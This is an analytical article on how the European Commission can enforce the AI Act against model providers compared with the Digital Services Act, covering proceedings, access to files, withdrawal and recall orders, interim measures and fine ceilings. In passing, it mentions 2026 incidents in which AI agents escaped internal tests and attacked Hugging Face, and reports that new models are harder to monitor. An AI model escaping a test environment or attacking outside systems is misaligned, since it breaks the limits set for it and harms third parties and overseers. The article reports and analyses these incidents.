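Under Article 66 of the DSA, in Prighter's text, the Commission may open proceedings when it suspects a breach. These can lead to a non-compliance decision under Article 73 and a fine under Article 74. A non-compliance decision is a formal finding that the company broke the law, in which the Commission can order changes within a set time. While a case is open, national authorities cannot act on the same conduct, and the Commission can make the company's commitments binding and order interim measures.

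The AI Act uses "proceedings" in a narrower sense than the Digital Services Act. Under Article 5 of its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission opens proceedings against a model provider to decide on a fine. It can request information, run tests, issue orders and adopt interim measures without opening proceedings. The AI Act has no separate non-compliance decision, so a formal finding of breach normally comes with a fine.

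The number of proceedings the AI Office has opened will be a poor measure of its activity, because it will leave much of that activity out. The Office could send 30 information requests, test three models and have the Commission order the withdrawal of one without opening any proceedings. Under the DSA, withdrawing a service would normally require an open case. The implementing regulation also does not require the Commission to announce when it opens a proceeding.

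Opening a case gives the AI Office few new powers, so it has little legal reason to open one before it expects to impose a fine. If it waits, the time from opening to fine would look shorter than in a DSA case, even if the whole investigation took just as long. But the Commission may open cases early to show that it takes an incident seriously. Its reported plans to proceed against OpenAI and Anthropic may be an example.

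### No AI Act proceeding publicly open in December 2026

The Commission had not announced a proceeding against any model provider under the AI Act by December 2026. In October, however, Constantin passed on a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico wrote that the Commission had started an investigation. Both articles described the information requests, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed in December that the Commission had gone no further.

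Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the alleged breach would be that the companies prepared poorly for the tests, and the attacks would be evidence of it. The companies would probably object that the Act exempts research, so the Commission would first have to explain why the Act covers a risk assessment made inside a laboratory.

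### The company's right to reply

Before it fines a company under either law, the Commission must send preliminary findings and consider the reply. In December 2026 it sent Meta preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in a case it had opened in April 2024. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission relied partly on Meta's own annual risk reports, which showed the risk had stayed largely unchanged over four reports. Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and answer in writing, and the Commission will consult the board of national coordinators.

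*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* contains the detailed rules for DSA cases. The rules for model providers copy much of it, with a few differences.

| | DSA | AI Act: models |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply | 14 days | 21 days |
| Maximum length of the reply | 50 pages, or more if the Commission agrees | 50 pages |
| Subject of the reply | The alleged breach and the measures the Commission is considering | The alleged breach |
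| Time limit for a fine | Five years, at most ten with interruptions | Five years, at most ten with interruptions |
| Deadline for finishing the case | None | None |

The Commission's draft of March 2026 gave model providers at least 14 days to reply to its findings, the same minimum as in Article 79 of the DSA. The final text gives them at least 21, counted from the next working day. If the Commission sent its findings on Monday 1 February 2027, the earliest deadline it could set would be Monday 22 February. The provider can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

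Three weeks is a short time for a company to explain thousands of test runs, but it will already know most of the facts from the earlier information requests. It is less likely to know in advance how the Commission interprets them.

The page limit allows about 235,000 characters, not counting annexes that contain only evidence and are proportionate. Under the DSA, a company can exceed the limit if it shows that a complex point cannot reasonably fit. The AI Act's regulation omits this exception, which is odd because model cases are likely to involve harder technical arguments than most platform cases. For example, a provider could put its test data in annexes, but not its explanation of why ten attempts at a task were enough.

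Neither regulation provides for an oral hearing, which companies in EU antitrust cases can request.

Article 79 of the DSA also limits the Commission's final decision to objections that the company has had a chance to answer. The AI Act's rules for models do not repeat this, but the same principle follows from the general right to a defence in EU law. This could slow a case about a fast-changing product, because if the provider released a successor model after the findings, the Commission would have to send further findings before it could fine the provider for that model too.

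### Who may read the Commission's file

The company has no access to the file until it receives the preliminary findings. Its own staff can then see every document the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named to the Commission may read the whole file without redactions, and they may not tell the company what the confidential parts contain. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must inform the Commission and confirm they no longer have the documents.

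These restrictions protect outsiders who give evidence. If Hugging Face voluntarily handed over its reconstruction of the attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, it would agree under Article 9 of the implementing regulation that the Commission may give access to the reconstruction. OpenAI's lawyers and experts could then study it in detail, but Hugging Face could still ask the Commission to keep its security arrangements from OpenAI's own engineers.

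The drawback is that the people who know the model best cannot check all the evidence against it. If the file contains a rival's confidential test results, an outside expert must judge, without help from the company's engineers, whether the comparison is fair. Outside experts have one week from receiving access to ask the Commission for a version they can share with the company. The Commission grants this only if the company cannot defend itself properly without it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the defence.

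### Closing a case, reopening it and running out of time

If the Commission opens proceedings against a model provider and then finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 of the implementing regulation requires it to close them by decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must first let that company comment. A DSA case also ends by decision if the Commission finds no breach.

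The Commission can reopen a case against a model provider if the measures it requested do not work, if the provider breaks its commitments, if the information behind the closure was incomplete, wrong or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground covers newly discovered capabilities, while the DSA refers more generally to changed facts. For example, if the Commission closed a case in 2027 and researchers found a year later that criminals could use the model to attack hospitals, it could reopen the case even if the provider had told the truth throughout. But to fine the provider, it would still have to prove a breach, such as a failure to update the risk assessment.

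Under both laws the Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a breach is ongoing, the five years start when the breach ends. Every investigative step restarts the period. For AI models, these steps include information requests, requests for access to a model and invitations to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years unless there is a court case.

For example, a provider sends an incident report several weeks late, in May 2027. The Commission could normally fine it until May 2032. If the Commission asked about the delay in April 2030, it would have until April 2035, and further questions could extend this to May 2037 at the latest. The period stops running while the EU courts are considering the Commission's decision. (The regulation also mentions periodic penalty payments, which do not exist for model providers, probably because its drafters copied the wording from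 the DSA.)

These limits are so long that they put little pressure on the Commission to finish. Under the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which sets competition rules for the largest digital companies, the Commission should try to reach a non-compliance decision within 12 months of opening a case. The DSA and the AI Act contain no such target. A company can rely on the general right to have its case handled within a reasonable time, but courts rarely annul a decision for delay unless the delay damaged the company's defence.

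## Ordering a model changed, restricted, withdrawn or recalled

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to change its model or take it off the EU market. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, allows three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate".

| Part of Article 93(1) | What the Commission can require | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Point (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
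| Point (b) | Measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Point (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

A "request" under Article 93 is in practice an order, because Article 101 allows a fine for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out the requested measure.

Point (a) covers the basic duties of every model provider. If a company that received one of the August copyright letters still does not publish its training summary, the Commission can set a deadline. If the company misses it, it risks a fine for ignoring the measure as well as for the missing summary.

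Point (b) requires evidence from an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission does not have to prove that the model will cause harm, but it needs evaluation results that support a "serious and substantiated concern". Alarming results from ENISA's September tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would not satisfy point (b) unless ENISA was acting for the Commission under Article 92. A qualified alert would not satisfy it either. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first. It is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade-press article.

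A worrying test result may not be enough to determine what the provider should change. If a model shows a dangerous ability only with its safeguards off, the Commission would also need evidence that attackers can get round them. With that evidence, the Commission could require stronger filters, identity checks for customers who do security work, or closer monitoring of suspicious use.

Point (c) has no condition of its own. The Commission does not have to try milder measures, evaluate the model or formally establish a breach first. EU law's general principle of proportionality still limits the use of this power, because the Commission would have to explain to a court why a lesser measure was not enough. That would be hard if the problem were a missing training summary and much easier if the model were helping people attack hospitals.

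### The missing reference to Article 55

Point (a) names only Article 53, on the basic duties, and Article 54, on the EU representative of a foreign provider. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

The omission of Article 55 could be a drafting mistake, since Article 91, which covers information requests, refers to Articles 53 and 55 together. But lawmakers may have left Article 55 out deliberately because its duties depend on technical judgement. On that reading, the Commission must test a model itself before telling the provider how to make it safer, so safety measures belong under point (b).

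If the omission of Article 55 was deliberate, it leaves a gap in the Commission's powers. A provider that protects its model poorly against theft breaches Article 55, but an evaluation of the model's abilities might never reveal this. A provider that fails to report an incident does not create a risk that a "mitigation measure" would obviously reduce. The Commission could fine both providers but might not be able to order them to fix the problem.

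One of the Act's recitals supports a wider power. According to the text on Springlex, an unofficial site for EU legislation, compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, up to a recall, and the recital makes no exception for Article 55. Article 88 also gives the Commission the power to enforce all of Chapter V. A provider could reply that a recital cannot add an article to a list, and that Article 88 establishes who enforces the rules but leaves the means of enforcement to later articles.

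The Commission could get round the problem by using point (c), which refers to no particular duty, to restrict a model's supply until the provider improves its security. A court would probably try to avoid the strange result that the Commission could take a model off the market for poor security but could not order better security.

The gap matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because any breach that led to their summer incidents would most likely be of Article 55. Point (a) does not clearly apply, and the Commission has not announced an evaluation that could support using point (b). It could still use point (c) or negotiate.

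### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The Commission can settle with the provider of a systemic-risk model instead of issuing an order. If the provider makes a suitable offer during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make it binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. He expects the first dialogues to influence later ones. If they produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

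For example, a provider whose agents escaped from a test could promise to run hacking tests only on machines with no internet connection, let an outside expert check the logs, and tell the Office about any escape within a day. The Commission would get these changes without first testing the model, and the provider would avoid an argument about whether the Act covers internal tests. If the provider of an ordinary model neglected its copyright duties, it could not settle its case this way, because Article 93 allows binding commitments only on systemic risks.

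The DSA's broader rule on commitments has produced some very specific promises. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok had just launched in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed beforehand whether the rewards programme would be addictive, particularly for children. It said it intended to suspend the programme as an interim measure, and TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another one that would get round the withdrawal, and in August the Commission made these commitments binding.

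On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta about reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. According to The Brussels Times, users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool, and Meta promised to cut this to two. Meta will fill in details such as the user's name and the post's address automatically, and let people choose a category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation. It will also remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts that urged people to consult a lawyer before reporting. Users who appeal against a moderation decision will be able to explain why and attach up to three files.

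Meta has four months to make these changes. The commitments settled only part of the case. The Commission closed two other parts because it found no grounds to continue, and it is still investigating deceptive advertisements, disinformation and the visibility of political content.

Anyone with an account can count the clicks in Meta's reporting tool, and French users would notice if TikTok brought back its rewards, but outsiders can't easily see whether an AI company has disconnected its test machines from the internet. AI safety commitments would therefore need terms on how the Office checks them, such as regular access to logs or visits by an outside expert.

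The sanctions for breaking a commitment also differ. Article 74 of the DSA explicitly allows a fine for breaking one. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", but a company could argue that a measure it offered itself was not requested. The Commission could still reopen its case against the company and seek a fine for the original breach.

The public may also learn less about commitments made by AI providers. Article 80 of the DSA requires the Commission to publish its decisions on commitments, but neither Article 93 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation on model cases does. Unless the Commission publishes its AI decisions voluntarily, researchers and customers will not know what breaches to look for.

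### What each order means for a model

A manufacturer can withdraw a dangerous toaster by stopping shops from selling it, and recall it by asking customers to send theirs back. Article 3 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. It defines "making available on the market" for models too, as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU, whether for payment or free of charge.

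The table applies these definitions to models by analogy. The last two columns are interpretations, since neither the Commission nor a court has ruled on the point.

| Order | Definition in Article 3 | Model that runs on the provider's computers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | None, but "making available" covers models | Supply only to vetted customers, or without risky functions | Stop offering some versions, or offer them only to vetted users |
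| Withdrawal | Preventing the supply of a system that is in the supply chain | Accept no new customers, and perhaps stop supplying existing ones | Delete the files from the provider's pages and ask other sites to do the same |
| Recall | Having a system returned, taken out of service or disabled | Cut off existing customers | Ask everyone who has a copy to delete it |

Suppose an American company runs its model on its own computers and sells access through an API to 4,000 businesses in the EU. The company could carry out any of these orders within hours by changing the settings of customers' accounts. Officials could check that it had complied by opening an account.

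The difference between withdrawal and recall is unclear for a model offered through an API. If each answer through the API counts as a new act of supply, a withdrawal would cut off everyone, and a recall would add nothing. If the supply happens when a customer signs up, existing customers would keep access until a recall. The Commission can avoid this question by specifying in its order which customers the provider must cut off and when.

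An order to withdraw a model would probably cover the company's own products, such as its chatbot, as well as the API. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model that its provider builds into its own AI system counts as placed on the market.

The order would apply only to the EU market, so someone in the EU could still reach the model by making their connection appear to come from elsewhere. The company could also keep using the model in its own laboratory. The attacks of summer 2026 began during internal tests, so taking OpenAI's models off the European market would not have stopped agents in an American test environment from attacking Hugging Face. A measure aimed at how the company runs its tests would have been more useful.

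Suppose a company published the weights of a systemic-risk model under an open licence. People have since downloaded them 40,000 times, and other developers have posted hundreds of modified versions. The Commission still has authority over the model despite the open licence. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not systemic-risk models, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

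The company can delete the model's files from its own pages, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove their copies, publish a warning and stop updating the model. It cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer. It may also be unable to withdraw permission to use the model, because common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable.

The definition of a recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return or disabling, so the company would probably comply by making a serious effort, even if most copies stayed in use. It also could not be negligent merely for failing to do something impossible. The Commission would do better to list specific steps in its order than to require a "recall" and argue later about what the company should have done.

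The Commission would find it even harder to get modified copies withdrawn. Under Article 93, it could order another developer to withdraw its version only if the modification was large enough to make that developer a model provider, and most modifications are far smaller.

A recall would also mostly affect law-abiding companies, which would delete their copies while criminals kept theirs. It would still make the model harder to find for people who had not downloaded it. The largest models also need servers that few people own, so cloud companies that stopped hosting one would cut off many users. However, Article 93 applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission would have to ask cloud companies for help and could not use the article to compel them.

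An order on an open model is most effective before anyone can download the model. The clearest power to act that early is the power to impose interim measures, but its legal basis is disputed.

### Businesses that built on the model

An order to withdraw a model binds its provider, but it would also immediately affect businesses that built products on the model. For example, if an Irish company's customer-service tool depended on the model's API, the tool would stop working. The company would have broken no rule, and Article 93 does not give it a right to comment before the Commission decides.

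The company's chances of compensation would depend mostly on its contract with the model provider. The company could challenge the Commission's order in the EU courts only if the order affected it directly and individually. One customer among thousands would find it difficult to show that the order affected it individually.

A business that runs a downloaded model on its own servers would be better off, because its product would keep working and the order itself would not forbid it to use its copy. It would still have to decide whether to rely on a model that the Commission considered dangerous and that nobody was updating, and its customers or insurers might require it to stop.

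Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises software teams to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk. He thinks a recall is unlikely, but notes that even a restriction could remove particular versions or functions. He recommends that teams build their software so that a setting controls which model it uses, and that they try out a second provider or a model on their own servers at least once. He cites the US blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly access can disappear.

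The Commission could reduce the harm to customers by giving them time to switch to another model. For instance, it could order a provider to stop accepting new customers immediately and cut off existing ones after 60 days. That would suit a slow-moving problem such as persistent copyright breaches. If criminals were using the model to attack hospitals, the Commission might have to order an immediate withdrawal and accept the disruption.

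### Interim measures and the dispute over them

Under Article 5(3) of its July 2026 implementing regulation on model cases, the European Commission can order interim measures if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that a breach appears likely on a first examination. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

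Interim measures under Article 70 of the DSA rest on a similar test, but the Commission can use them only in a case that might lead to a non-compliance decision. The order must apply for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. Article 5(3) sets no such time limit. It also applies only "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading the power ends when the Commission opens a case. The drafters probably meant that the Commission could act even before opening a case, but a company would be entitled to rely on the wording.

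CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the power from its draft. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation allow such measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go further than the law it implements. It also objected that providers would have no right to be heard, and that the measures could disrupt many products built on a model and be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". If the power stayed, it wanted the Commission to prove a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text keeps the power without that requirement.

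The objection about the right to be heard is the weakest of these, because model providers already have that right under Article 94 of the AI Act. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

The argument about legal basis is much stronger. The regulation cites two articles of the AI Act as its basis. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set out how it evaluates models, and Article 101(6) lets it set out the procedure for fines. Keeping a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a step towards a fine. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about an EU jobs network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it. Lawmakers also wrote interim measures into the DSA itself, which suggests they knew how to grant that power when they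 wanted to.

The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already gives it this power. Point (c) lets it restrict or withdraw a model without opening proceedings, and a temporary restriction is a milder use of that power. On this view, Article 5(3) gives providers more certainty because it sets out what the Commission must show in an emergency.

In the antitrust case *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end a breach would be useless if irreparable damage could happen before the final decision. The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous AI model, particularly an open one, because no later decision could bring back copies already downloaded.

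But in *Camera Care* the Court found the power in the legislation itself. The case would therefore help the Commission show that Article 93 includes emergency orders, but not that an implementing regulation can create them. CCIA Europe has the stronger argument if the Commission relies on Article 5(3) alone. The Commission would be safer basing an urgent order on Article 93(1)(c) and using Article 5(3) only to explain the urgency.

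This solution works less well for unreleased models. A developer about to publish a model's weights could argue that it is not yet a provider and that the Act's research exclusion still covers its work. Article 5(3) explicitly covers preventing a release, but the Commission would still need to identify a likely breach. It could argue that the developer failed to assess the model's risks during training, when the Commission's guidelines expect the systemic-risk duties to begin.

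The ordinary deadline for directly challenging the implementing regulation passed in October 2026. A company that received an interim order could still argue, in a case against that order, that Article 5(3) is invalid.

Disobeying an interim order under the AI Act may also carry no penalty of its own. Article 74 of the DSA lists disobeying such an order as a ground for a fine, but Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only measures under Article 93. This is another reason for the Commission to base its orders on Article 93.

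### When a company ignores an order

The Commission can legally cut off a company's access to the EU market, as the Associated Press reports in KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. But it cannot physically take a model off the market, so it depends on the company to carry out the order. If the company refuses, the Commission has to go through the whole procedure for a fine, and no daily penalty builds up in the meantime.

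A company with large European sales would be unlikely to take that risk. It would be more likely to sue and ask the General Court to suspend the order during the case. Suspensions are hard to obtain. In 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice refused to suspend Amazon's duty under the DSA to publish an archive of its advertisements, although he accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm.

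A developer with no offices or paying customers in Europe has less to lose, so it might publish a model for free and ignore both the order and the fine. Article 93 does not allow the Commission to order internet providers to block the developer's website.

The DSA offers more tools against a company that refuses to comply, but makes it harder to remove the service. When the Commission finds that a platform has broken its systemic-risk duties, Article 75 requires the platform to draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit. The board of national coordinators has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough. If the platform does not carry out the plan, the Commission can impose daily penalties. AI models have no equivalent procedure, so the AI Office would have to write any plan and reporting duties into its order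 or the company's commitments.

Blocking a platform is the last resort under Article 82 of the Digital Services Act. The Commission must have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm. It must allow at least 14 working days for comments before asking the coordinator in the platform's home state to act. The coordinator can then ask a national court to restrict access temporarily, normally for four weeks at a time, but only if the breach involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. For X, that would be an Irish court.

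The Commission can order a model off the market by itself, but it needs a national authority and a judge to block a social network. One reason for the stricter procedure is that blocking a platform stops its users from speaking there, which affects freedom of expression far more directly than withdrawing one of several competing models. A court's blocking order does have the practical advantage that internet providers can carry it out without the company's help.

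### The Commission's September warning and what followed

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could evaluate models, demand measures to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

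Regnier was describing powers already in the Act and did not announce an order. According to etailment, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. It would have to establish that before ordering a restriction, because a model that exists only in a laboratory is not on the market.

The Commission had announced no order under Article 93 by December 2026. It had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only information requests, according to the spokesperson Bloomberg quoted. For other companies, the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that no order was issued, because the Commission does not have to publish such orders. A withdrawal would be hard to hide from customers, but an order to improve internal tests could easily stay confidential.

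In November, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

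The Commission's November questions could lead to a milder measure. Uuk reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the companies have already fixed the weaknesses, the Commission would struggle to show that an order is "necessary and appropriate". If they have not, the AI Office would learn from their answers which commitments to ask for.

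## Setting a fine: the 3 percent and 6 percent ceilings

Both laws tie the maximum fine to the company's turnover, meaning its income from sales. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Article 74 of the DSA lets it fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of turnover for breaching its obligations and up to 1 percent for obstructing an investigation. Under both laws, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

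### What the Commission can punish

The table lists the conduct that can lead to a fine. The AI Act column follows the current text of Article 101 on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

| Conduct | DSA: maximum | AI Act, models: maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law's duties | 6 percent | 3 percent or €15 million |
| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1 percent | 3 percent or €15 million |
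| Not answering a request for information | 1 percent, if the Commission made the request by decision | 3 percent or €15 million |
| Refusing an inspection or access | 1 percent | 3 percent or €15 million, for refusing access to a model |
| Ignoring an order to change something | Daily payments, and 6 percent if the breach continues | 3 percent or €15 million |
| Disobeying interim measures | 6 percent | Not listed |
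| Breaking binding commitments | 6 percent | Not listed separately |
| Misusing documents from the Commission's file | 1 percent | Not listed |

A model provider that withholds a document from the AI Office therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that never tested its model for dangerous abilities. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum fine for a platform that withholds a document is one sixth of the maximum for neglecting its systemic-risk duties. The AI Act's single ceiling suits the Office because it depends on what developers tell it.

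It is unclear whether lawmakers intended Article 101 to have a single ceiling. They could have copied the DSA's lower ceiling, as they did in Article 99 of the AI Act, where the maximum fine for misleading a national authority about an AI system is 1 percent of turnover or 7.5 million euros. Article 101 may have a single ceiling only because lawmakers kept the article short.

The Commission can also impose the DSA's 1 percent fines on outsiders it may question under that law, such as a platform's auditors, whereas Article 101 allows fines only against the model's provider.

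### The ceilings for a small and a large company

The next table applies the percentages to two imaginary companies, with worldwide turnovers of 300 million and 20 billion euros.

| Maximum | Turnover of €300 million | Turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, any offence | €15 million | €600 million |
| DSA, breach of duties | €18 million | €1.2 billion |
| DSA, wrong or missing information | €3 million | €200 million |
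| DSA, daily payments | About €41,000 a day | About €2.7 million a day |

For the smaller company, 3 percent of turnover is 9 million euros, so the AI Act's ceiling is the fixed sum of 15 million euros. The same ceiling applies to every company with a turnover below 500 million euros, because 3 percent of 500 million is 15 million.

The AI Act's ceiling is lower than the DSA's only for companies with a turnover above 250 million euros. Below that, the AI Act's fixed sum of 15 million euros is more than 6 percent of turnover, the DSA's ceiling. A developer with sales of 50 million euros could in theory be fined 15 million under the AI Act, or 30 percent of a year's sales, but at most 3 million under the DSA. Article 99 of the AI Act applies the lower of its two limits to small companies, but only for fines under that article. A small model provider would have to rely on the general principle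 of proportionality, which Article 101 also mentions.

A company that breaks several duties may face more than one ceiling. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X separately for each of three breaches and applied the 6 percent limit to each fine. If the Commission read Article 101 the same way, it could fine the larger company in the table up to 600 million euros for inadequate safety tests and up to another 600 million for lying about them. The company could reply that Article 101 allows "fines not exceeding 3 %", in the plural, which might mean that all the fines in a decision share one limit.

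### Daily payments

Under Article 76 of the DSA, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments to make a company supply information that the Commission has demanded by decision, submit to an inspection, obey interim measures, keep its binding commitments or comply with a non-compliance decision.

The limit on daily penalties is awkwardly worded. Prighter's text sets it at 5 percent of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Read literally, this might let the Commission demand 5 percent of a year's turnover every day, which would add up to a full year's turnover after 20 days. Lawmakers almost certainly meant "average daily worldwide turnover", the phrase in the DSA's parallel rule for national authorities. On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros has an average daily turnover of about 54.8 million, so the limit would be about 2.7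 million euros per day.

Under the DSA, a platform that refuses information the Commission has demanded by decision risks a fine of 1 percent of annual turnover plus these daily payments, which would reach at most 5 percent after a full year. The total could reach 3 percent, the AI Act's ceiling, after 146 days. A platform that refuses for a few weeks therefore risks less than a model provider, but one that refuses for a year probably risks more.

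The 2026 implementing regulation and Article 101 both mention periodic penalty payments for model providers, but neither creates them. Article 101 only tells the Commission what to consider when it fixes "the fine or periodic penalty payment". Neither text sets a rate or a starting date, or lists the orders that payments could enforce. A passing mention is not enough, because the Commission needs a clear legal basis for any penalty. Lawmakers could have added daily payments to Article 101 in July 2026, when they introduced them for AI systems, but they did not.

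If a provider continues its breach after a fine, the Commission must therefore repeat the whole procedure. The threat of a second fine puts less pressure on the provider than a penalty that grows daily, particularly if the provider expects the second case to take as long as the first.

### Which year's turnover counts

The ceiling under both laws depends on turnover "in the preceding financial year", meaning the last full year before the decision. In the X case, the Commission used 2024 because it issued its decision in December 2025, although the breaches had started in 2023.

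This makes a large difference for a fast-growing company. AI companies often publish annualized revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. That figure is a projection, not the turnover of any financial year.

Suppose a developer has a turnover of 600 million euros in 2025, and its monthly revenue rises evenly from 100 million in January 2026 to 1 billion in December. In December, newspapers would report annualized revenue of 12 billion euros, but its turnover for the year would be 6.6 billion.

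| Basis | Amount | 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover in 2025, for a fine in December 2026 | €600 million | €18 million |
| Turnover in 2026, for a fine in January 2027 | €6.6 billion | €198 million |
| Annualized revenue in December 2026, which does not count | €12 billion | €360 million |

The Commission could raise the ceiling elevenfold by waiting a few weeks. It would have good reason not to rush a decision on such a company in the last months of a year, unless it planned a small fine anyway.

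The rule can also work against the Commission if a company sells its business before the decision. EU antitrust law has a similar rule, and in *Britannia Alloys* (2007) the Court of Justice let the Commission use an earlier year because the company had no turnover left in the most recent one.

The DSA uses the definition of turnover in the EU's merger rules, which covers sales of products and services in the company's ordinary business, after deducting discounts and value added tax. Money from investors and the company's valuation do not count. The AI Act does not define turnover, but the Commission will probably use the same definition. A developer valued at 100 billion euros could therefore face a ceiling of only 15 million euros under the AI Act if it has few sales.

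### Whose turnover counts in a group

X argued that only the turnover of its Irish subsidiary should count, because the Commission had addressed the original designation to that company. The Commission instead treated the provider as the whole "single economic unit" that Elon Musk controls. This concept comes from EU competition law, which often holds a parent company responsible for its subsidiaries. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), Musk was the majority shareholder of X.AI Holdings, which owned all of X Holdings, the sole owner of the Irish company. The Commission made Musk and the three companies jointly liable, so it can collect the full fine from any of them.

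The Commission had asked for the turnover of everything Musk controls but received only X Holdings' turnover. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025), the fine was lower than expected and did not depend on the revenue of Musk's wider businesses. The Commission said the fine would have been below the ceiling even if only X Holdings' turnover counted.

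The Commission has less support in the legal text for basing a model provider's fine on group turnover. The law firm Freshfields reads the 3 percent in Article 101 as a share of group turnover. But the article refers to the turnover of "providers", which the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model. Article 99, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to an "undertaking", the term EU competition law uses for a whole economic unit. A company could argue that lawmakers deliberately chose a narrower word in Article 101.

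A group with a turnover of 20 billion euros might put its model business into a subsidiary with a turnover of 300 million. The ceiling would then be 15 million euros if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, and 600 million if the group's turnover counts.

The Commission probably has the better argument, because Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and a fine of €15 million would do little to deter such a group. In *ILVA* (2025), a data protection case, the Court of Justice also used the whole group's turnover to set the ceiling. But the judgment doesn't settle the question for Article 101, because the EU's data protection law refers to undertakings. The question doesn't arise if the parent company puts the model on the market under its own name, because the parent is then the provider.

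X.AI Holdings disputes the Commission's approach in its pending appeal, arguing that the idea of a single economic unit has no place in the DSA (summarised in Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). If the court agreed, the Commission would find it even harder to use the idea under the AI Act, which does not define turnover.

### The three DSA fines

The Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA by July 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The table compares each fine with its 6 percent ceiling, calculated from group turnover.

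| Company | Fine | Turnover | 6 percent | Fine as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million (three fines) | Not public, at least €2 billion | At least €120 million per breach | At most 38 percent for any one breach |
| Temu | €200 million | PDD Holdings: about €50 billion in 2024 | About €3 billion | About 7 percent |
| AliExpress | €550 million | Alibaba: €122 billion | €7.3 billion | About 7.5 percent |

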